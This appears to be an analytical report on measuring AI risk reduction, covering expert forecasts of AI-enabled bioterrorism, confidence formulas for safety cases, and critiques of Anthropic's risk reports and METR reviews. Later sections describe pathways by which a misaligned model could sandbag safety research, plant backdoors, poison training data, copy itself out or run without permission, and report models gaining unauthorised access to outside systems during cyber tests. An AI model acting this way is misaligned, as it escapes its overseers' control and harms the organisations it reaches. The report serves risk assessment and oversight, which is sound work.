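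| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk | Minimum expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, the minimum for an epidemic to be counted. A full estimate of expected harm also requires the average size of an epidemic. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that AI help for novices could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, and put the harm at about 12,000 expected deaths or $100 billion a year. Those figures imply an average of more than a million deaths per epidemic and a value of about $8 million per life. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar median estimates,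 with a lot of uncertainty.

In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the safeguards removed most of the added risk, but they were combined in one package. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a package in which developers would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material would also have to screen their customers and orders. The package therefore combines an access control, protection of the model's refusals and a measure outside the AI industry.

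The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't show how much each measure contributes. One expert might think the AI safeguards alone would lower the risk to 0.5% and screening alone would lower it to 1%. Another might think the reverse. Both could agree on 0.4% for the whole package but give a government opposite advice about what to do first. Each figure is also a group median, so the difference of 0.85 percentage points may not match any one expert's estimate of the package's effect.

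Screening could also stop people who don't use AI. If it cut the original risk from 0.3% to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 percentage points to reach the final forecast of 0.4%, twice the 0.1 points we get by subtracting 0.3% from 0.4%.

To divide the credit, researchers would have to ask experts about each measure alone and in every combination. With three measures, each expert would have to make eight forecasts, including one with no measures. Some of the credit would still be hard to divide, because the measures can depend on each other. People can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and keeping the weights private does little good if the developer's own service answers dangerous requests. Private weights and protection against jailbreaks might therefore prevent few deaths separately but many together.

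### A fall of 0.44 points

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study that covers a much wider range of harms. In it, 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks, from false information to weapons, would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They considered two scenarios, one where organisations and governments carry on as they are and one where these institutions make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Average estimated severity was between 0.36 and 0.53 points lower with the efforts, with a median reduction of 0.44.

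Those points don't measure risk reduction, because the steps on the scale are very unequal. "Substantial" harm (level 3) means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" harm (level 4) goes up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm (level 5) means more than a million. Suppose a typical harm kills 50 people at level 3, 100,000 at level 4 and two million at level 5. A policy that turns a 10% chance of severe harm into a 10% chance of substantial harm lowers the average score by 0.1 points and prevents about 10,000 expected deaths. A policy that turns a 10% chance of catastrophic harm into a 10% chance of severe harm also lowers the average by 0.1 points, but prevents 190,000 expected deaths.

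The experts' probabilities of catastrophe are easier to interpret. The probability over five years fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, and from 16.6% to about 7% for races between AI developers or states. Both falls are roughly ten percentage points, but that is less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities and more than half of the risk from races. Saeri and colleagues caution that the largest risks may have fallen furthest simply because they had the most room to fall.

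Even these probabilities combine very different outcomes. More than a million deaths counts as a catastrophe, and so does a financial loss of more than $100 billion. These thresholds equate one death with $100,000, about a hundredth of the value that US regulators often use. An intervention that prevented such a financial loss could therefore score as well as one that prevented a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions of each level of harm may not be equivalent.

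They also kept the description of the mitigation efforts brief, because details such as a share of national income might have biased the answers. So one expert might have imagined strict licensing while another imagined better voluntary testing. The study is useful for deciding which risks need attention, but a developer can't use it to choose a safeguard. It also suggests that experts don't expect moderate efforts to be enough, since every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

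### Checking the experts

Elicited numbers have an advantage over vaguer judgements because people can sometimes find out that their numbers were wrong. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the median expert thought the yearly risk of an epidemic would rise to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025.

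If the forecasts were consistent, experts who learned this should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. A later survey by the same institute suggests they didn't. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about a similar epidemic in 2028, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The survey had different participants, some of whom may not have known about o3's result, and used a slightly broader definition. Still, it is a reason to be careful about inferring a new risk level from a benchmark score, as SaferAI's method does.

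The later survey also included forecasts of a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a non-profit. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in molecular biology. Some could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some with biological safeguards removed.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
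| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting, came closest. The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about laboratory work, but the groups were too small to show that forecasting skill generally matters more than subject knowledge.

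The success rates correspond to about five people without AI and four with it, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped a little. But it shows that a forecast of 27% was far too high for those models. Newer models may help more, though the respondents later predicted a success rate of only 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026.

All the groups made the same kind of mistake, so averaging their answers could not have removed it. Forecasters also expected AI's success on the virology test too late, then expected practical help in the laboratory too early. Shifting every forecast by the same amount would therefore correct one error and worsen the other.

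These mistakes would have been much harder to see without numbers, because a panel that had predicted "meaningful assistance" from AI could have defended almost any result. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate across all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Their estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues present the narrower range in the second survey as a sign that the new information built consensus. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of them may have moved towards the group, which would narrow the range without making the estimate more accurate.

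The yearly risk is almost impossible to check. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence for the lower figure, even though the higher figure is five times as large.

Researchers can learn much more by asking about the steps between an intervention and the harm it is meant to prevent, as they did with the laboratory trial. For example, before a government requires DNA screening, experts could forecast what share of suspicious orders suppliers would catch. Inspectors could then place test orders and count how many are caught. This would replace one guess in the calculation with a measurement, though it would not establish how many deaths screening prevents.

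## Safety cases: confidence is not risk reduction

Placing test orders with DNA suppliers can make a risk estimate more reliable, but it doesn't by itself make an epidemic less likely. Similarly, some of AI developers' safety work changes their systems, and some only changes how confident they can be about the risk. Confidence is the probability that a claim or argument is correct, not the risk the claim describes. A safety case includes both kinds of work, so readers can easily mistake a better argument for a safer system.

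### From a top claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its writers split this into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result. They also write down the assumptions, called side-claims, that connect the steps. A defeater is a doubt that could undermine any part of the argument.

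*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands part of a template that Goemans and colleagues had published for cyber misuse. That part covers new kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can't test for in advance. The developer instead argues that it would detect such an attack and take its AI system offline within seven days: up to one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for staff to revise the safety case, and one for the company to shut the system down.

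Each of these three claims needs evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A fourth side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps. The fragment therefore has three judgements about evidence and four side-claims, or seven parts in total.

Barrett and colleagues assessed the fragment using Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then search for defeaters, and either resolve them or accept the doubts that remain. They calculate confidence only after these steps.

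### Why seven parts need 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues tried two formulas. If the parts are independent and all of them must hold, the assessor can multiply their probabilities:

confidence = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

The more cautious formula adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a part is one minus its probability:

confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ).

They illustrated the formulas with invented probabilities:

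| Part of the argument | Evidence supports the claim | Side-claim holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shut the system down within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| No delay between steps | | 80% | 80% |
| **Whole fragment** | | | **17%** |

The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the cautious formula guarantees no confidence at all.

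They then asked what confidence *p* an assessor would need in each part to reach 95% overall. Multiplying the confidences gives *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%. Adding the doubts instead allows each of the seven parts about 0.71% of the 5% total, so *p* is 99.29%. A full safety case would have many more parts. With 100 of them, each would need about 99.95%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such high figures, especially for predictions about people. One part of the fragment depends on whether executives would switch off a profitable system.

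Both formulas assume that every part must hold. Multiplication also assumes that the parts are independent, but adding the doubts does not require independence, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing, however closely they are related. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum requires independence too.

The parts of this fragment are probably related, since the same team and budget might support both monitoring and shutdown. If seven parts each have a 95% chance of holding, multiplying those chances gives a 70% chance that all seven hold. But if the parts always hold or fail together, the chance is 95%.

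The formulas also penalise thoroughness. If a developer writes down an eighth assumption and is 99% sure of it, the calculated confidence falls, even though the argument depended on that assumption all along. A regulator therefore can't compare two developers' confidence figures unless the developers divided their arguments in similar ways.

### Simulated experts and a ranking of doubts

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts to estimate probabilities, so they ran a Delphi study with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies played 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst, and answered each question in up to five rounds.

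On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Good calibration doesn't require much insight, though. If 40% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, including the worry that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns. It gave only a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning, the extra training used to test what it can do.

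When the team repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points. Barrett and colleagues see this as an advantage because outsiders can reproduce the estimates. But such agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, as with the simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' cyber study. The averaging also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, so copies that revised their answers in response to the others counted for less.

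They also suggest an order for investigating doubts. Developers should start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that might force a major redesign. They can rank the rest with a score, shown here with equal weights:

priority = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort.

For example, new kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on detection within one day. Refuting this doubt would raise confidence in the fragment from 17% to 25%, and the doubt's score is (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38. Refuting the doubt about managers ignoring the shutdown protocol would raise confidence only to 20%, and that doubt's score is (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. The developer should therefore investigate detection first.

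That order seems sensible, but adding the probability to the gain can produce strange results. A doubt that is 90% likely to be right but makes no difference to overall confidence would score 1.5 and come first if it took as much effort as the detection doubt. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the weights matter a lot and recommend testing different ones.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

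Low confidence in a safety argument doesn't mean disaster is likely, because a company might have a poor argument for a harmless system. To estimate risk, an assessor also needs to judge how dangerous the system would be if the argument were wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine these quantities as

assessed risk = (risk if the argument is right × chance it is right) + (risk if it is wrong × chance it is wrong).

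Suppose a developer argues that the risk of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The assessed risk is (0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.000595, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

| Change | Risk if right, per 10,000 | Confidence | Risk if wrong, per 10,000 | Assessed risk, per 10,000 |
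|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% | 100 | 6.0 |
| Claimed risk halved | 0.5 | 95% | 100 | 5.5 |
| Confidence raised | 1 | 99% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Risk halved only if the argument is wrong | 1 | 95% | 50 | 3.5 |
| Risk halved in both cases | 0.5 | 95% | 50 | 3.0 |

Halving the claimed risk barely changes the total risk, while raising confidence in the argument to 99% cuts the total by two thirds. A safeguard that still works when the argument is wrong can also greatly reduce the total. For example, an emergency shutdown might do so if it limits the damage from attacks that the developer wrongly thought impossible.

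The risk if the argument is wrong is usually the hardest number to estimate. If it were 1 in 1,000, the original assessed risk would be about 1.5 in 10,000. If it were 1 in 10, the assessed risk would be about 51 in 10,000.

Ord and colleagues developed the formula for very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. One safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far higher than the estimated risk.

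The argument had a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that our planet's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. They corrected the argument and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which lowered the estimate but did not make the collider any safer.

A second, independent argument can reduce the chance of error. If the AI developer had two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time, and the assessed risk would fall to about 1.2 in 10,000. In practice, two arguments that rely on tests of the same model might both fail if the model recognises the tests.

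### Should a metric credit greater confidence?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a system should take greater confidence into account. If the best estimate of the risk falls from 6 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the regulator should use the new estimate. But this fall is not a risk reduction in the sense used to compare safeguards, because the system is as dangerous as it was before.

Suppose the developer pays for an outside review that would find 80% of the flaws that could make its argument wrong, with no false alarms. Since the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, the reviewers have a 4% chance of finding a flaw. If they find nothing, confidence rises to about 99% and the assessed risk falls to 2.03 in 10,000. If they find a flaw, the assessed risk rises to 100 in 10,000. The average is (0.96 × 2.03) + (0.04 × 100), or about 6 in 10,000, the same as before the review.

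As with a release test, the benefit depends on what the developer does if the review finds a flaw. If the developer would cancel the release, the review's value of information is 4% of a 1 in 100 risk, or 4 in 10,000. Otherwise the review prevents no harm, although a clean result would still lower the assessed risk.

A metric should therefore credit a review for the flaws it could catch and how the developer would respond to them, whatever the review finds. Otherwise, a developer could claim a large risk reduction from a review whose results it planned to ignore. Assessors should still update their risk estimate after a review finds no flaws, but report that update separately from changes to the system.

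### Formulas that give implausible answers

All this assumes that an assessor can put a reasonable number on confidence. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways of doing so. For nine of them, they found examples that gave implausible results. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce and modify.

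One technique combined evidence about 21 hazards into a score for how well that evidence supported the claim of safety. When Graydon and Holloway replaced good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08.

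Another technique gave 90% confidence in a system's safety when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that their method avoids such results because assessors check the logic before calculating anything. They would reject an argument with a hopeless hazard list at that stage. They no longer recommend multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use, however, and now choose a formula according to how the claims fit together. For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the choice matters a great deal:

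| How the claims support the conclusion | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, independent | Multiply confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important set of concerns | Average | 85% |
| Each independently supports the same conclusion | Multiply doubts | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby also revisited the seven-day shutdown. They argue that multiplying the probabilities is right in that case, because the company can revise its safety case only after detecting the attack, and each probability is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

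Some of the new formulas can still mislead. Suppose there is 99% confidence that a system controls each of 19 hazards, and 60% confidence that it controls a twentieth. The average is 97%, which is reasonable if only one of the hazards will ever arise and all are equally likely. But confidence that the system controls all 20 can't exceed 60%. An initial check of the logic might not catch this, since an assessor could accept a claim that is more likely true than false.

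Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples combines testing, which gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, with an analysis of the code, which gives 90%. If the methods are independent, together they give 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by a 90% chance that the methods are independent and adequate, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. But if the methods merely overlapped, testing would still support 95% confidence, so overall confidence should be at least (0.9 × 99.5%) + (0.1 × 95%), or about 99%.

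A formula with no known counterexamples might still give inaccurate results. Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different assessors reach similar figures, that harmless differences in how people write an argument don't change the result much, and that systems given higher confidence figures have fewer accidents. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had negative views of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view.

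### Arguments written too late

A different problem, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), is that safety cases for advanced AI mostly justify releasing a finished system, whereas engineers in other industries develop a safety case from early design until the system is retired. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and tests before release are only part of the argument that they are safe.

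They also fault the cyber template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch, so more precise probabilities would not have fixed its main weakness.

The criticism matters for a risk metric because a safety case written after development can do little except raise or lower confidence. If developers start the case earlier, they can respond to doubts by changing the training data, safeguards or design, which can reduce the risk itself.

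Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the figures to compare arguments and find weak points, which doesn't require trusting the final number. In one example with invented probabilities, they calculated that a faulty program would still pass its tests 33% of the time. Part of the problem was the test oracle, the standard used to decide whether each result was correct. Requiring a specification that was easier to test against cut the figure to 13%. An engineer who did this calculation would know to examine the oracle.

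Vague words can hide such problems, but so can numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby note that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision makers interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways. They also note that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on a low numerical risk estimate despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

Barrett and colleagues likewise conclude that estimating confidence can improve a safety case even if nobody should trust the total. In their fragment, they worried that managers might ignore the shutdown protocol, so they suggested an independent authority to oversee shutdown decisions. The developer would only learn from a more realistic drill whether its managers were likely to follow the protocol, but an independent authority could make a timely shutdown more likely.

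## How AI companies weigh their own safeguards

AI companies mostly have to judge their own safety arguments, because they know far more about their models and safeguards than outsiders do. Anthropic plans to publish its judgements every three to six months in a Risk Report. Each report rates the remaining risk from each of several possible catastrophes, using a word such as "low". Each rating covers the combined effects of training, monitoring, access controls and security.

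### From test scores to a word

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its staff use. For each threat, it describes how the harm could happen, what the models can do, how they behave and which protections are in place, and then gives a rating. The company also publishes a system card with each new model, which updates the latest Risk Report. By September, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, three of the four ratings had risen by a step:

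| Threat | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but still not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Model below the capability threshold |

The size of the step between ratings is unclear. The February edition rates three of the threats "very low" and sums up all four as "low". Its definition of a catastrophe also has no death toll or dollar amount. Anthropic uses the term in its "plain meaning", for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals elsewhere with legal definitions like the one in California's SB 53.

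The evidence behind the ratings includes many numbers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with the model's help rated that help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The company therefore applied classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights, and judged that these made the risk low but not negligible.

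The scores helped Anthropic decide that the model needed protections, but they don't measure how much each protection reduced the risk. If the company had to cut either the classifiers or the security around the weights, the scores wouldn't help it choose.

The February edition makes one numerical comparison between different threats. It says that if sabotage by AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from that catastrophe. This is correct whatever the original probability was, because a rise from 2% to 3% and a rise from 10% to 15% both add half of the original expected harm. But calculating how much harm that is still requires the original probability.

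Anthropic also considers both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Using both is a sensible precaution, since a company can look safer on the first measure just because its competitors have become more dangerous.

### Eight pathways and one sum

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks down the expected harm from misalignment into parts. It covers eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. The model could do safety research with less than full effort, or deliberately undermine a particular project. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers and run there on its own, or keep running inside the company without permission.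 It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic separates misalignment that arises naturally in training from misalignment that somebody engineers, for example by planting harmful training data. The total is then

risk = natural misalignment through the eight pathways + natural misalignment through other pathways + engineered misalignment.

Anthropic argues that the second and third terms are low, and spends most of its analysis on the first. It divides that term into three kinds of misalignment and calculates the expected harm from each as

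expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic gives its estimates of these factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low (chance and harm together) | | Low |

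In the formula, training changes can lower the chance of misalignment, while monitoring and security can lower the share of harm that gets through. An alignment test only provides evidence about the chance of misalignment.

Withholding a model from customers could greatly reduce the risk of customer misuse but barely affect the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a more powerful model that it does not plan to release. Keeping it from customers prevents them from misusing it. But Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from use by its own staff, who still have the model, than from outside use.

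### A claim that supports the others

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to secretly get around the company's oversight. If the models lack these capabilities, the absence of worrying behaviour is good evidence that they are not severely misaligned, and monitoring would probably catch them if they were. Strong covert capabilities would weaken both conclusions at once, much as a common-cause failure can disable several layers of protection.

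Suppose Anthropic is 90% sure of this claim. If it is true, there is a 1% chance of severe misalignment across many situations, and safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the harm. If it is false, the chance is 10% and safeguards prevent nothing. On average, the chance is 1.9% and the unprevented share is 46%, and multiplying these gives 0.87%. The correct figure is (0.9 × 1% × 40%) + (0.1 × 10% × 100%) = 1.36%, which is more than 50% higher. Multiplying the averages understates the risk because most of the chance of severe misalignment comes from the case in which safeguards prevent nothing.

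The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, makes a similar objection in words. He doubts that the safeguards would prevent much of the harm from a model that was misaligned in many situations without anyone knowing, because that model would already have escaped detection. Anthropic claims only that the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work in this case, and relies more on the case being very unlikely.

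In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, but left the overall rating at "low". That may be the right judgement, but the rating scale has so few levels that readers can't tell whether the risk stayed the same or rose within the category.

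### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems four times. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

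Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. A fourth incident, from January, was found in August in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on August 4. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

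None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic says its arguments probably still support a rating of "very low". It chose the higher rating of "low" because the incidents had made it less confident in them.

As thezvi points out, "very low" would have been hard to defend anyway, because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He also questions whether Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, since it didn't notice that its models were reaching the real internet until it went back to look. The wider search is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but it doesn't answer his question about how quickly Anthropic would detect the next one, and the January incident took about seven months to find.

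The two ratings also cover slightly different risks. The February edition included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, but according to thezvi, the August edition excludes them. All else equal, the narrower definition should have lowered the rating, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view changed.

### 133 million unfiltered exchanges

The August edition also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's use of classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers checked nothing on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025, when the company first deployed models with this protection, and April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to compare a model's answers and test its behaviour. About 50,000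 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have revealed this gap, because a classifier can be very accurate and still stop nothing on traffic that never reaches it. Its effect depends on both performance and coverage:

share of harmful requests stopped = share stopped where the classifier runs × share of harmful requests it covers.

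A classifier that stops 95% of harmful requests on 90% of traffic stops 85.5% overall, if harmful requests are spread evenly. With these invented figures, extending the coverage helps more than improving the classifier:

| Option | Stopped where it runs | Coverage | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| More accurate classifier | 99% | 90% | 89.1% |
| Full coverage | 95% | 100% | 95% |

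On the scale that chemical engineers use, the classifier has a risk reduction factor of 20 where it runs but only about 7 overall. Even a perfect classifier could not exceed 10 overall without better coverage.

Traffic is only a rough guide to coverage, because harmful requests may not be spread evenly across it. If the uncovered tenth of traffic contained only 1% of harmful requests, the classifier would still stop about 94% of all harmful requests. If attackers discovered the gap and sent half their requests through it, the classifier would stop only 47.5%. The figure of 133 million shows that the gap was large, but not how much risk it added. To estimate the added risk, Anthropic would need to know how many of the contractors had harmful intentions and what help they received.

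The February edition came out while the gap was still open. It listed real-time classifiers among the main protections against known weapons and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". According to thezvi, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low" in August. He found the change in a part of the August edition about chemical and biological weapons, so the gap is a likely reason.

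If Anthropic had made a numerical estimate in February, it would have had to write down how much traffic it assumed the classifiers covered, and a reviewer could then have asked which traffic they covered. The estimate would not necessarily have been more accurate, since Anthropic could still have assumed full coverage.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its reviews show that a reader can accept a rating without accepting the argument for it.

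In a 2025 pilot, METR examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to commit sabotage. METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's behaviour and the reliability of monitoring. In particular, the model could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, and did not think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

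In the next case, the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that a model trained by its usual methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals, that tests found no sign of them, and that the model could not have hidden them from those tests. Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but says that together they make dangerous goals very unlikely. It also claims that the model has limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans, which supports its argument that safeguards would stop the model from doing serious harm.

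These claims don't support the conclusion independently. If the model could hide its goals, the clean test results would be much weaker evidence. Some of the evidence is also hard to convert into an estimate of risk. For example, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few that the grader failed to assess. A low score is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows what chance of sabotage a score of 18 implies.

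METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and drew on its own measurements of the model's abilities. It agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support this rating.

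The reviewers' independence has limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they expect different terms in future.

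thezvi was less convinced than METR. He had expected stronger arguments, so reading the August edition made him somewhat less confident that the risk was low, and he would be inclined to call it "medium". He also notes that the words have no strict definitions. He and Anthropic could therefore agree on a probability of one in 500 and still choose different words, or choose the same word for very different probabilities.

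Outside experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. This estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's rating of "low", because the experts were considering the whole industry and future models, and counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. Readers can find these differences because the survey specified a time span and thresholds for harm, but it is much harder to work out what evidence would contradict a rating of "low".

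### Safety cases and legal duties

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which put its safety arguments in writing, and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. It made these changes after a research model gained limited access to the internet and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for about eleven days.

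A review at each of these points can prevent harm if OpenAI is willing to hold a model back. A periodic report is less likely to prevent harm if it covers models already in use. However, Anthropic also reviews models before its staff use them widely, so the difference between the companies is smaller than it looks. Anthropic at first allowed only limited use of its unreleased Model 2, in places with better controls.

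OpenAI also says that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, a claim outsiders could check in a drill. But that figure leaves out the time it takes to notice the problem. If detection takes a day, cutting the shutdown time to five seconds would make almost no difference.

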